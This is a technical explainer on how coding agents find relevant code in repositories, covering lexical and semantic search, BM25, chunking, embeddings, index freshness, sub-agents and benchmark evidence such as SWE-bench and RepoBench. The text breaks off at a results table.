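# How coding agents get knowledge of a whole code repository, and whether it helps them

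## What a coding agent needs to know about a repository

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools to search, read, edit and run code. Programmers use agents mostly on existing software, which is kept in a repository, meaning the project's files and the recorded history of changes to them. A repository usually holds far more text than any one task requires, and often more than the model can take in at once, so the model has to work from a selection. It can make that selection itself by searching as it works, or another program can prepare material beforehand. Researchers and companies have built many versions of both approaches. A method that finds the right code more often does not always let the agent finish more tasks, and much of the evidence concerns that gap.

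A repository grows by commits, each of which is a saved set of changes with a date, an author and a short message explaining the change. Users and developers report bugs and request features in issues, which are short texts on a hosting site such as GitHub. A developer with a solution writes a patch, a list of lines to remove and add, and proposes it in a pull request. Most projects also have a test suite, a collection of small programs that run parts of the code and check the results, so developers notice when a change breaks something.

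*Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (Tao, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 152 papers, defines the agent's task formally. The repository is a set of files *R* = {*f*₁, …, *f*ₙ}. Given a task description *q*, the agent must produce a change Δ*R* that makes the new repository *R*′ = *R* ⊕ Δ*R* correct at the point of the edit and consistent everywhere else. Consistency is the harder condition to meet, because code that depends on an edited function may be in a distant file that the task description doesn't mention.

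### One turn of the agent loop

The harness is the program around the model that supplies its tools, prompts and limits. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how the harness of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. The harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, definitions of the available tools, any standing instructions the user keeps in files, a note on the working directory, and the request itself. The model receives this text as tokens, which are mostly a little shorter than a word. It then generates either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command to search the files for a phrase. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its output to the prompt, and queries the model again. This repeats until the model generates a final message, which ends the turn. The harness can query the model hundreds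 of times in a single turn.

The model carries nothing over from one call to the next except through the prompt. Apart from what it learned in training, its only information about the repository is in its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. The context window is the maximum size of the context, counting input and output together. As the history nears that limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, a step called compaction. This frees space but may lose details that the agent had already found.

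### An example: the expired coupon

Suppose a small online shop runs on Python code, and someone on its support desk opens an issue titled "expired coupon still accepted in the evening". The relevant code is in three files.

```python
# checkout.py
def apply_code(order, code):
    coupon = find_coupon(code)
    if is_active(coupon):
        order.discount = coupon.amount

# coupons.py
def is_active(coupon):
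    return now() < coupon.expires_at

# clock.py
def now():
    return datetime.now()
```

Expiry dates in this shop are in UTC, the worldwide reference time, but `now` returns the server's local time. New York is five hours behind UTC in winter. On a server there, a coupon that expires at midnight UTC should stop working at 7 p.m., but the shop keeps accepting it until local midnight. The fix is one line in `clock.py`.

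An agent can draw on four sources of knowledge here. The first is the source files. Lexical search, which finds text by the words or patterns it contains, returns `checkout.py` and `coupons.py` for "coupon" but misses `clock.py`, which doesn't contain the word. Semantic search, which finds text with a similar meaning, may also miss `clock.py`, because a function that returns the time has little to do with coupons.

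A code graph is a network whose nodes are files, classes or functions and whose edges are relations such as calls and imports. Its edges lead from `apply_code` to `is_active` and then to `now`, regardless of the words in the files.

Written documentation can give an agent project rules that it can't get from search or the graph. An agent that has seen all three functions could resolve the complaint either by changing `now` to return UTC or by converting the expiry date to local time inside `is_active`. The shop's developer guide requires all times to be in UTC, so the agent should change `now`. Converting the expiry date instead would leave every other caller of `now` with the wrong time.

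The last source is commit history. An old commit message records when expiry dates moved to UTC. That commit did not change `now`, which still uses local time, so the agent can tell that the local time is a leftover and not a deliberate choice.

An agent could also reach `clock.py` without a graph by opening `coupons.py`, seeing the call to `now`, and following the import at the top of the file. To be useful, any source of knowledge prepared in advance has to improve on what a capable model finds with a search command and a few file reads, and this gets harder as models get better.

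Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 133 studies in *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* and found that current systems rely mainly on existing code and development tools, including feedback from running tests. Systems are increasingly using commit history. They still make comparatively little use of knowledge about a project's design and architecture, which documentation is best placed to provide.

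### Why the agent does not read everything

The simplest way to avoid missing `clock.py` would be to put all of the shop's code into the prompt. This would work for a small project, but larger ones run into limits on prompt size and cost, and there is some evidence that the extra code also makes the agent's results worse.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark of tasks from twelve popular Python projects. The average task came with a repository of 3,010 files and 438,000 lines of code, excluding tests. At roughly ten tokens per line, that is more than four million tokens. GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input, according to OpenAI's specification page, *GPT-6 Astra*. Every current Claude model has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *Models overview*. The accepted fixes for the SWE-bench tasks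 changed 33 lines on average, or about one line in 13,000.

Many repositories do fit into a million tokens, and for those the obstacle is cost. OpenAI doubles its input price for prompts above 272,000 tokens, to $20 per million, so the first call to GPT-6 Astra with a 900,000-token repository costs $18. Each later call sends the same text again. Providers can reuse their earlier computation when a new prompt begins with exactly the same tokens as the last one, which is called prompt caching. OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal rate for the reused part, so resending the repository still costs $1.80 per call. The first call and thirty later ones would cost about $72 before any charge for output, and the window would have only 22,000 tokens of input left for the rest of the work. The same reading costs about $13 with Claude Fable 5.2, at the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* of $8 per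 million input tokens and $0.20 per million from the cache. Neither total includes extra fees for writing to the cache.

The evidence that irrelevant code does harm is older and less clear-cut. Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2, a 2023 model, the text of each issue along with files picked by BM25, a standard keyword-ranking method. When they raised the limit from 13,000 to 50,000 tokens, the share of needed files in the prompt rose from 29.6% to 51.1%, but the share of issues the model solved fell from 1.96% to 1.22%, or from about 45 of the 2,294 issues to 28. In 2025 the database company Chroma tested 18 newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 4, and reported in *Context Rot* that they became less reliable as the input grew, even on simple tasks. Anthropic also warns in its documentation that accuracy and recall degrade as the token count rises.

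*What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?* (Sam-Bodden, 2026) reports a more recent experiment, which tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 70 tasks whose fixes touch at least two files. The model had to write each patch directly, without searching or running tests. It solved 19 tasks when given the complete files that needed editing, which averaged 25,426 tokens. It solved 25 when given a trimmed version of the same files, averaging 6,876 tokens, that kept the code to be changed and dropped most of the rest. The difference could be chance (*p* = 0.07), and the trimming also revealed where the edit belonged. Still, the roughly 18,500 extra tokens per task brought no measurable benefit. None of these tests used a model from late 2026, so distraction is the least certain of the three obstacles today. The other two, size and price, can be calculated.

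### The SWE-bench task format

Most experiments on how agents use repositories take their tasks from SWE-bench or one of its descendants. A task consists of an issue, a snapshot of the repository from just before the fix, and a set of hidden tests. The agent receives the issue and the snapshot and has to produce a patch. The evaluators apply the patch and run the tests, some of which failed on the old code and should pass after the fix, while the rest already passed and should still pass. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

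Jimenez and colleagues built the tasks from about 90,000 pull requests. They kept the merged ones that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. They then ran the new tests before and after each fix and kept only the cases where at least one test went from failing to passing, which left 2,294 tasks. The coupon bug would be a typical task. Its hidden test might set the clock to eight in the evening in New York and check that the shop refuses the code.

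Many of the original tasks had vague descriptions or unfair tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of them and published the 500 that passed as SWE-bench Verified, which became the standard measure of coding ability. The research group Epoch AI runs the benchmark with a simple loop and a few tools for shell commands and editing. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that the group also deletes all commits later than the issue, since an agent could otherwise look up the human solution in the history.

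OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, after auditing 138 of its tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that 59.4% of these had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. That is about 82 tasks, or a sixth of the benchmark. In one, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that does not appear in the issue, so a correct patch that uses a different name fails. OpenAI also found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce the accepted fix or details of the task text from memory for some tasks. The company recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where top scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing that benchmark, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of its tasks were broken and withdrew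 the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

These faults matter less when researchers compare two ways of supplying context to the same model, because both versions face the same bad tasks. But the faults still tend to hide real differences between the two. A model that remembers the fix doesn't need to search for it, and an agent will fail a task with an impossible test however much it knows about the repository. A result of "no improvement" on SWE-bench Verified is therefore weaker evidence than it looks.

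### What a study can measure

Some studies stop at the question of whether a method found the right code. Researchers first fix the gold context, the code that annotators or the accepted fix mark as needed for the task. Recall is the share of needed code that the method retrieved, and precision is the share of retrieved code that was needed. Say that annotators mark all three files in the coupon example as needed, and that a search for "coupon" returns five files: `checkout.py`, `coupons.py` and three newsletter templates. Recall is 2/3, or 0.67, and precision is 2/5, or 0.4. The usual way to combine them is F1, their harmonic mean:

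F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.4 × 0.67 / (0.4 + 0.67) = 0.5

A method that returned the entire repository would have perfect recall and almost no precision, and F1 would be close to zero.

The result depends heavily on what counts as needed. If we count only the files that the accepted fix changed, the agent needed just `clock.py`, and the same search has a recall of zero. Jimenez and colleagues used this stricter standard. With room for 27,000 tokens, BM25 found every edited file in about 40% of their tasks and none in almost half.

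Other studies let the agent finish and measure its resolution rate, the share of tasks for which its change passes the hidden tests. Small differences in this rate mean little. When Sam-Bodden repeated a run that had solved 25 of 70 tasks (36%), using identical prompts and settings, the model solved 23, and the outcome changed on six tasks.

Cost needs its own accounting because tokens have different prices. Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Context Has a Price*, calculate it as

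cost = *U* + *cC* + *pO*

Here *U* is the number of uncached input tokens over the whole run, *C* the number of cached input tokens and *O* the number of output tokens. The unit of cost is the price of one uncached input token, so a cached token costs *c* units and an output token costs *p*. For GPT-6 Astra, at its ordinary rates, *c* is 0.1 and *p* is 5. If a harness puts 14,000 tokens of retrieved code into the first prompt and the run takes thirty calls, that code costs 14,000 units on the first call and 1,400 on each of the other 29, or 54,600 in all. To break even, it has to reduce the cost of the agent's searching by at least that much.

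Finally, time is how long the user waits for the finished patch. It depends on how many calls the model makes, how much it writes and how long each command takes to run. A method that first builds an index or a graph also needs time to do so.

These four outcomes (code found, task solved, cost and time) can move in different directions within one experiment. Yang and colleagues gave open-weight Qwen models a package of retrieved code at the start of each task. The agents issued 18% to 34% fewer search and read commands, but their runs cost 33% to 42% more when cached tokens were priced at one tenth of the normal rate. The resolution rate did not change on 217 held-out tasks from SWE-bench Verified.

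## How agents search source files

An agent's simplest search tool is grep, a command that prints every line containing a given piece of text. Not counting import lines, a search for `coupon` in the online shop returns three lines from `checkout.py` and two from `coupons.py`, each with its file name and line number. The agent can then open either file at the matching line. More elaborate tools rank the results, or look for code with a similar meaning even if it uses different words.

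### Exact text and regular expressions

Grep also accepts regular expressions, which are patterns that can match many pieces of text. The pattern `expir(ed|es|y)` matches "expired", "expires" and "expiry". *Semantic & agentic search*, a documentation page for Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, gives the example `import.*PaymentService`, which matches any line where `PaymentService` comes after `import`. To find where the shop defines its clock function, an agent can search for `def now\(`, where the backslash marks the bracket as ordinary text. The pattern `\bnow\(` also finds calls to the function. The `\b` matches only at a word boundary, so the search skips a function called `know`.

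Grep only compares characters, so a search for `\bnow\(` returns both the shop's own `now` and the call to `datetime.now()`, a function of the same name in Python's standard library. Telling the two apart requires analyzing the program's structure, which is what code graphs are for.

Grep reads the files on every search, so its results always match the current code, but this gets slow in a very large repository. ZenML's *Fast Regex Search Indexing for AI Agent Tool Performance*, a summary of engineering work at Cursor, reports that some searches took more than 15 seconds and delayed the agent. Cursor's solution was an index that lists which files contain each n-gram, a short run of characters. To find `PaymentFailedError`, the search tool can look up a few n-grams from the name and run the full pattern only on the files that contain all of them.

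A faster grep still depends on the agent knowing what text to look for. The usual failure is vocabulary mismatch, where the search and the code use different words for the same thing. JetBrains' *Building a RAG Pipeline for Semantic Code Search* (2026) gives the example of an agent looking for where session tokens get refreshed, when the programmer may have written `renew` or `rotate` instead of "refresh".

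### Ranking files with BM25

Grep doesn't put the most useful matches first, and in a large repository a common word can match thousands of lines. BM25 gives each file a score for a query of one or more words, so the agent or harness can take the top few. Lù (2024), in *BM25S*, gives the version that the search library Lucene uses:

score(*Q*, *D*) = Σ IDF(*q*) × TF(*q*, *D*) / (TF(*q*, *D*) + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × |*D*| / *L*))

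IDF(*q*) = ln((*N* − *n* + 0.5) / (*n* + 0.5) + 1)

*Q* is the query, *D* is a file, and the sum runs over the words *q* of the query.

Inverse document frequency (IDF) gives rare words more weight. *N* is the number of files and *n* is the number that contain the word. If 10 of a project's 200 files mention coupons, "coupon" has an IDF of 2.95. If 190 of the files contain `return`, its IDF is 0.05 and it hardly affects the ranking.

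TF, the term frequency, is the number of times the word occurs in the file. It appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so each further occurrence adds less than the one before. With *k*₁ at 1.5, a common setting, the fraction in a file of average length is 0.4 for one occurrence, 0.67 for three and 0.87 for ten, and it never reaches 1. A higher *k*₁ makes the fraction level off more slowly.

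The last part of the denominator corrects for file length. |*D*| is the number of words in the file, and *L* is the average over all files. A long file is more likely to contain any given word, so a match in it is weaker evidence that the file is about the subject. But some files are long because they cover more subjects, and full correction would rank them too low. The setting *b* therefore adjusts the correction from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and is often 0.75.

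In this example, the query is the issue's title, "expired coupon still accepted in the evening", and the whole collection is the three functions. "Coupon" is the only query word that occurs in any of them. It is in two of the three files, so its IDF is ln(1.5 / 2.5 + 1) = 0.47. The average length is 8.67 words.

| File | Occurrences of "coupon" | Length in words | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| `coupons.py` | 2 | 7 | 0.29 |
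| `checkout.py` | 3 | 14 | 0.27 |
| `clock.py` | 0 | 5 | 0 |

`coupons.py` has the top score, 0.47 × 2 / (2 + 1.5 × (0.25 + 0.75 × 7 / 8.67)) = 0.29. `checkout.py` uses the word more often but scores slightly lower because it is twice as long. `clock.py` contains none of the query words, so its score is zero whatever the settings.

These counts depend on how the program splits text into words. Lù's splitter treats an underscore as part of a word, so `find_coupon` is one word and doesn't count as an occurrence of "coupon". Lù's software can also apply a stemmer, which strips endings so that "expired" and "expires" both become "expir". But "expired" would match `expires_at` only if the program also split names at underscores. With both changes, `coupons.py` would gain a second matching word. `clock.py` would still score zero, because BM25, like grep, can't find a file that shares no words with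 the query.

BM25 takes little computation to run. Lù's program calculates every word's contribution to every file's score in advance, and most of these contributions are zero and take no space. To answer a query, it adds the stored numbers for the query's words. Editing a file after the index is built makes some of these numbers wrong.

### Cutting code into chunks

Semantic search represents meanings as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and compares them. A single vector for a 2,000-line file would blend together everything the file does, so an indexing program first cuts files into chunks. A search returns only whole chunks, so the position of the cuts determines which lines are returned together.

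*How Does Chunking Affect Retrieval-Augmented Code Completion?* (Wu, Jahangirova and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method, a sliding window. The program cuts a file into chunks with a fixed number of lines, and each chunk repeats the last few lines of the one before. With 60-line chunks and a 15-line overlap, chunks begin at lines 1, 46, 91 and so on. This works in any programming language, but a chunk can end in the middle of a function. Suppose the shop's three functions were in one file and the program cut it every three lines with no overlap. The first chunk would end at `if is_active(coupon):`, and the line that applies the discount would be in the next chunk along with `is_active`.

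*cAST* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) shows how splitting source files into fixed-size chunks can cause errors. In its example, a split separates the method `compute_stats` from the line that returns its result. A model that receives only the first chunk incorrectly predicts what the method returns and writes code that doesn't work.

The alternative is to split files at the boundaries of classes, functions and other units of code. A parser can turn source code into an abstract syntax tree, in which the large branches are classes and functions and the smaller ones are statements and expressions. The simplest way to use the tree is to make each function a chunk, but this leaves out code that isn't in any function, such as a table of settings. Another option is to keep only declarations: class headers, fields and the first lines of methods. This gives a compact outline of each class, but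 a search can't find code inside method bodies.

Zhang and colleagues' method, cAST, keeps all of the code. It works from the top of the tree downwards with a size limit, which it counts in characters other than spaces and line breaks:

1. If a branch fits within the limit, keep it whole.
2. If a branch is too large, split it into its own smaller branches and treat each of those in the same way.
3. Merge small neighbouring branches into one chunk for as long as they fit.

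In the shop's combined file, `apply_code` has 98 such characters, `is_active` has 50 and `now` has 29. With a limit of 100, `apply_code` becomes one chunk and the two short functions share another. With a limit of 60, `apply_code` is too long for one chunk, so the program splits it between parts of the function.

Syntax-based chunking needs a parser for each language that can handle the version in use, including any extensions. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that if an indexing program silently drops files it can't parse, the gap later looks like a bad search result. The agent gets no sign that the file was never in the index. Chunking by syntax also doesn't bring together related code from different files. In the real shop, `is_active` and `now` are in different files, so no chunk contains both.

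### From chunks to vectors

An embedding model is a neural network that converts text into a vector. Its makers train it to give texts with related meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The indexing program runs every chunk through the model and stores the resulting vectors with their file paths and line numbers. When an agent sends a query, the search tool runs the query through the same model and compares its vector *q* with the vector *c* of each chunk. The usual comparison is cosine similarity:

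cos(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ × ‖*c*‖)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. The denominator multiplies their lengths, so only their directions affect the result. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of entries, but this example uses invented vectors with two entries each to keep the arithmetic short. Suppose the query "coupon works after it expires" has the vector (3, 4), the chunk with `is_active` has (4, 3), and the chunk with `now` has (5, 0). All three vectors have length 5. The query's similarity to `is_active` is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 0.96, and its similarity to `now` is (3 × 5 + 4 × 0) / (5 × 5) = 0.6. In the same way, semantic search can give `clock.py` a score above zero and still rank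 it too low to be useful.

The tool then returns the chunks with the highest similarity. *Semantic Code Search* (partiaga, 2026) describes a design for the hosting company GitLab in which a search takes the 64 nearest chunks by default. It groups them by file, merges overlapping line ranges, and returns up to 20 results with paths and line numbers, so the agent can open just those parts.

An agent can learn from an empty grep result that a word isn't in the repository. A plain nearest-neighbour search can't show that something is missing, because it always returns the nearest chunks, even if they are irrelevant. For example, an agent that searches a shop's code for where it handles gift cards will get a list of plausible-looking files even if the shop has no gift cards. GitLab's tool therefore adds a confidence level, calculated from how the scores are spread across the results.

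Semantic search also has trouble distinguishing between methods that do similar things. For example, when the query was for a method that finds a single namespace by name, an earlier GitHub model retrieved `find`, which returns a list, instead of `findOne`. The two methods have almost the same wording and purpose, and the model gave them similar vectors. Grep would do better here if the agent already knew the method's name.

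### Training an embedding model

GitHub trained its newer model with contrastive learning. Each training example has a query, a chunk that answers it and several chunks that don't, called negatives. Training adjusts the model to bring the query's vector closer to the right chunk and push it away from the negatives. GitHub used a standard formula for this, the InfoNCE loss:

loss = −ln( exp(*s*⁺ / *τ*) / Σ exp(*s*ᵢ / *τ*) )

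*s*⁺ is the similarity between the query and the right chunk, and the sum covers the right chunk and all the negatives. *τ* is a constant that controls how sharply the formula separates close scores. The fraction is the right chunk's share of the total, and the loss falls towards zero as that share approaches 1.

Let *τ* be 0.1 and suppose the right chunk has a similarity of 0.8, a near miss has 0.7 and an unrelated chunk has 0.1. Their shares are 73%, 27% and less than 0.1%. The model therefore learns almost entirely from the near miss rather than the unrelated chunk, so GitHub searched for what it calls hard negatives, code that looks right but isn't. For the query "How is the stop word table populated?" the right answer is a function that loads the table from a file. The hard negatives include functions that load other words into a table and functions that read stop words from a file without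 filling the table.

Cursor trained its embedding model on records of agents' work sessions. An agent often runs several searches and opens several files before it finds the code it needs, so the record shows what an earlier search should have returned. A language model uses these records to rank the code by how much it would have helped. Cursor then trains the embedding model so that its similarity scores match the rankings, according to a summary of Cursor's *Improving agent with semantic search* (2025) by Plushcap, a site that summarises company blogs.

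This could in principle help with the coupon bug. Training a model only to match descriptions to functions gives it no basis for connecting a complaint about coupons with `clock.py`. But if many recorded sessions start with a complaint about something happening at the wrong hour and end in code that reads the clock, a model trained on them can learn to connect the two. It will also learn any mistakes in the rankings, since the rankings are one language model's judgement of what would have helped.

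### Keeping the index up to date

Vectors describe the code as it was when the program indexed it. Recomputing them all after every edit would be wasteful, so the program has to work out which files have changed. Cursor does this with a tree of hashes called a Merkle tree. A hash is a short string calculated from a file's contents, and even a small edit to the file changes the hash. Each folder also has a hash, calculated from the hashes of everything in it, so the top folder's hash covers the whole repository.

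Cursor's server and the user's computer each keep such a tree. If the two top hashes match, nothing has changed. If they differ, the program compares the hashes one level down and follows only the branches that differ. Suppose a repository has 1,000 files in ten folders, each with ten subfolders of ten files. To find a single edited file, the program compares one hash at the top and ten at each of the three levels below, which makes 31 comparisons instead of 1,000. It then uploads only that file, as Engineer's Codex's *How Cursor Indexes Codebases Fast* explains. Cursor's documentation said this check ran every five minutes. When a file had been modified, the program replaced its vectors, and when a file had been deleted, it removed them.

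The same hashes speed up a new user's first index, which used to take more than four hours for a large repository. Copies of one repository within a team are 92% identical on average, according to The Decoder's *Cursor slashes codebase indexing from four hours to 21 seconds*. Cursor therefore starts from a teammate's index and processes only the differences. It also uses the hashes to check that the new user has a copy of a file before including it in search results, according to Plushcap's *Securely indexing large codebases*.

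An index that updates every five minutes can still be out of date, because a coding agent may search it seconds after editing a file. If the agent has just changed `now` to return UTC, a semantic search could return the old chunk, and the agent might conclude that its edit had failed. Switching to another branch, a parallel version of the project, can change hundreds of files at once. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends labeling every chunk with the version of the source it came from, so that a search tool can discard or replace the chunk if that version is no longer current. The agent can also open the file before relying on a search result.

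### Merging two rankings

Lexical search is good at finding exact names and semantic search at matching descriptions, so many systems run both. Tao and colleagues trace the combination of BM25 and embeddings to several early systems for generating and repairing code. The two scores are hard to combine because they're on different scales. A BM25 score can be 0.29 or 29, depending on the collection and query length, while cosine similarity never exceeds 1.

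One solution is to rescale both scores to run from 0 to 1 and take a weighted average. Another is to ignore the scores and use only the positions in each list. The best-known rule of this kind is reciprocal rank fusion:

score(*D*) = Σ 1 / (60 + rank of *D*)

The sum runs over the lists that contain *D*. The constant is conventionally 60, which keeps the top few ranks from counting for much more than those just below them.

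Suppose an agent asks where the shop's code gets the current time when it checks whether a coupon has expired. BM25 ranks `coupons.py` first and `checkout.py` second, and doesn't return `clock.py`. Semantic search might rank `clock.py` first, followed by `coupons.py` and `checkout.py`. The merged scores are then 1/61 + 1/62 = 0.0325 for `coupons.py`, 1/62 + 1/63 = 0.0320 for `checkout.py` and 1/61 = 0.0164 for `clock.py`. Merging moves `clock.py`, the file with the bug, from first place in the semantic search results to last, because BM25 missed it.

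Fusion favours files that both methods find. This removes many false matches, but it also lowers the rank of files that only semantic search can find, which are the reason for adding semantic search. The effect is mild in a long result list, but if the harness passes only the top two files to the model, `clock.py` is left out.

### Agentic search

So far each method has taken one query and returned one list. In agentic search the model reads the results, decides what they tell it, and writes the next query. It also decides which files to open and when it has seen enough. With nothing but grep and a command for reading files, an agent could solve the coupon problem like this:

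1. Search for `coupon` and get five lines from two files.
2. Read `coupons.py` and notice that `is_active` calls `now`.
3. Search for `def now\(` and get `clock.py`.
4. Read `clock.py`, which returns local time.
5. Search for `\bnow\(` to see what else uses the function before changing it.

The agent searched for "coupon", a word from the issue, and found a file containing `now`. Searching for `now` then led it to `clock.py`, which no single query drawn from the issue would have found.

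Agents can also use search tools other than grep. Cursor's documentation described an agent that used semantic search to find a starting point, then grep to trace references from it. The agent now relies mainly on grep and file reads, according to a company reply in the forum thread *Semantic search isn't being used / isn't in agent toolset?*. Yu and Phillips (2026) argue in *Post-training open-weight models for large-scale code search* that an agent still needs an index when the collection is very large, because each grep is slow and the model has to call it many times.

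Each search step takes time and costs money. *Introducing SWE-grep and SWE-grep-mini* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2025) reports that agents in two products from the company Cognition often spent more than 60% of their first turn retrieving context. A search commonly took 10 to 20 rounds, each made up of one call to the model and the commands that followed from it. The rounds run one after another because the model has to wait for the results of each before it can plan the next.

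The results also stay in the context. Say an agent searches for 15 rounds, and each round adds 2,000 tokens of output. By the time it starts to edit, the agent has read 30,000 new tokens, and the harness has sent 210,000 cached tokens again. With cached tokens at a tenth of the normal price, this costs as much as 51,000 uncached input tokens, or about 51 cents with GPT-6 Astra. If the agent then needs 20 more calls to write and test its fix, resending the search results costs another 60 cents, even though most of that text may come from irrelevant files.

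An agent can also stop searching too early. After step 2, it could convert the expiry date inside `is_active` without looking at `clock.py`, and the coupon test might pass even though this is the wrong fix for the shop.

### Handing the search to a sub-agent

A sub-agent is a second run of the agent loop with its own, initially empty context. The main agent sends it a question such as "where does the shop decide whether a coupon has expired?" and waits. The sub-agent searches, reads files and follows false leads in its own context, then returns a short answer, so the main agent's context grows only by the length of that answer. In the example above, the main agent might receive 1,500 tokens of relevant code instead of 30,000 tokens of search output. The sub-agent's tokens still cost money, but it can run on a smaller, cheaper model.

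An agent can also search faster by running several commands at once. Pan and colleagues trained their search model, SWE-grep, to run up to eight commands in each round and to finish within four rounds. For the coupon issue, the first round could include searches for `coupon`, `expir`, `discount`, `utc` and `datetime`, and the search for `datetime` would find `clock.py` immediately. Guessing many words in parallel is a crude but effective way to deal with vocabulary mismatch. Parallel searching helps less when one step depends on another. For example, an agent that doesn't guess `datetime` has to read `coupons.py` before it knows to search for `now`.

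Designers differ on what the sub-agent should return. Cursor's sub-agent summarises what it found. Pan and colleagues object that a summary by a fast, weaker model may contain a wrong conclusion, which the stronger model then treats as fact. Their sub-agent returns only file names and line ranges, so the main agent reads the code itself. *CodeGrep* (2026) describes a variant that runs before the main agent starts and adds a list of candidate files to the main agent's first prompt.

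The main agent doesn't see anything that a sub-agent read but left out of its report. A sub-agent asked about coupons might read the developer guide's rule about UTC and omit it as irrelevant, which would leave the main agent unable to choose between the two possible fixes. If the main agent judges the report incomplete, it has to search again and repeat much of the same reading.

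## Experiments that choose the context in advance

An agent that searches for itself can take a different path on every run, which makes it hard to tell how much any one piece of code contributed to the result. Many researchers avoid this problem by selecting code from the repository themselves, putting it in a single prompt, and having the model write its answer without opening any other file. If they change only the selection, any difference in the results beyond chance comes from the code in the prompt. The runs are also short and cheap, so a study can include thousands of tasks and detect differences of a point or two.

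This design is older than coding agents. It comes from research on code completion, the editor feature that suggests the next line as a programmer types.

### Completing a line that depends on another file

A completion model can often guess the next line from the file that is open in the editor. To find out whether other files help, researchers need lines that the model can't guess from that file alone. *CrossCodeEval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2023) finds such lines automatically. A program replaces a file's import from elsewhere in the project with an empty class, then runs a checker that reports undefined names. Any name it reports must come from another file. The program cuts off the original file just before the first use of that name, and the model has to finish the statement.

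In one example, the model has to complete a test for a class called `CaseConverter`. The right method is `camel_to_snake`, but the model calls `convert_camel_to_snake`, which doesn't exist, because the name of the test suggests it. When the prompt includes the class, the model calls the right method.

The benchmark has 9,928 examples from 1,002 repositories in four languages. StarCoder, a model with 15.5 billion parameters, exactly reproduced 8.82% of the Python statements when the prompt contained only the current file. This rose to 15.72% when the prompt also included up to five ten-line chunks that BM25 retrieved from other files, using the last ten lines before the cursor as the query. Adding the correct answer to the query, which no real system could do, raised the score to 21.01%, so better search terms alone added about five points. Without the answer in the query, retrieval tripled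 the score in C#, from 4.47% to 13.57%, but raised it only from 6.35% to 8.31% in TypeScript.

*CrossCodeEval* used one way of selecting code. Liu, Xu and McAuley (2023), in *RepoBench*, compared several with the same model, an early OpenAI completion model that was also called Codex. The model had to predict the next line of a file. In the hardest setting, that line was the file's first use of something imported from another file. The benchmark calls the definition of the imported item the gold snippet. These are the results for 10,867 Python lines:

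| Code added from other files | Lines predicted exactly |
|---|---|
| None | 26.75% |
| Random snippets | 28.06% |
| Gold snippet only | 30.59% |
| Gold snippet last, after random snippets | 31.35% |
| Snippets ranked by embedding, best match first | 30.99% |
| Snippets ranked by embedding, best match last | 32.12% |

The selection that scored highest didn't always include the gold snippet. Evidently, code other than a definition can also help a model write a line, and other code from the same project can supply naming habits or related functions. Even random snippets helped a little, although Liu and colleagues could run that condition only once. The order of the snippets changed the score by about a point, and results were best when the closest match came last, next to the line the model had to write.

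### Searching again with a first draft

The extra five points in *CrossCodeEval* came from a query that contained the answer. A real system doesn't have the answer, but it can have the model guess. *RepoCoder* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) does this by searching with the unfinished code, having the model write a draft, and searching again with the draft as part of the query. The model then writes a new version using the new results.

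Suppose a programmer in the online shop is writing a function to redeem gift cards and has got as far as `card = find_card(code)`. RepoCoder measures similarity as the number of words that two pieces of code share, divided by the number of different words in both. This line shares no words with the body of `is_active`, which is `return now() < coupon.expires_at`, so the similarity is 0. A first draft might continue with `datetime.now() < card.expires_at`. Ignoring punctuation, this shares two words with the body of `is_active`, `now` and `expires_at`, out of six different words. The similarity is now 2/6, or 0.33, and the second search can find the shop's existing expiry check even if the draft is incorrect.

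Zhang and colleagues tested the system on 373 function bodies from six Python repositories and checked the results with the projects' own tests. GPT-3.5-Turbo completed 87 correctly from the current file alone, 143 after one search, and 159 after a second search that included its draft in the query. It also completed 159 when the query included the true code instead, so the draft was as useful for searching as the real answer. Third and fourth rounds brought no further improvement.

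The researchers also traced where the useful snippets came from in cases where RepoCoder succeeded and the current file alone was not enough. When the task was to complete a call to one of the project's own functions, 88% of the snippets came from files that shared an import with the current file, and only 9% came from files that the current file imported. The search mostly found other places where programmers had done something similar, so it helps less in a repository with little repeated code, as the researchers acknowledge.

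Each round of retrieval delays the suggestion, and many lines can be completed without it. In *Repoformer*, Wu, Ahmad and colleagues (2024) found that much of the retrieved code didn't improve the models' output or made it worse. They trained a model to predict whether retrieval would improve its answer, and to skip the search if not. This made completion up to 70% faster without reducing accuracy. A coding agent also chooses whether to run another search, but these completion systems retrieved code every time unless someone built in a way to skip it.

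### The files changed by the real fix

A completion task specifies where the model should write, but a GitHub issue usually doesn't, so the selected context has to include both the code that needs changing and the code it depends on. To measure how much a perfect choice of files would help, Jimenez and colleagues gave Claude 2 either the files that BM25 ranked highest or the files that the accepted fix had changed (the "oracle" selection) in the original SWE-bench study. In a third condition, they cut the oracle files down to the changed lines and 15 lines on either side.

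| Code in the prompt | Issues resolved, out of 2,294 |
|---|---|
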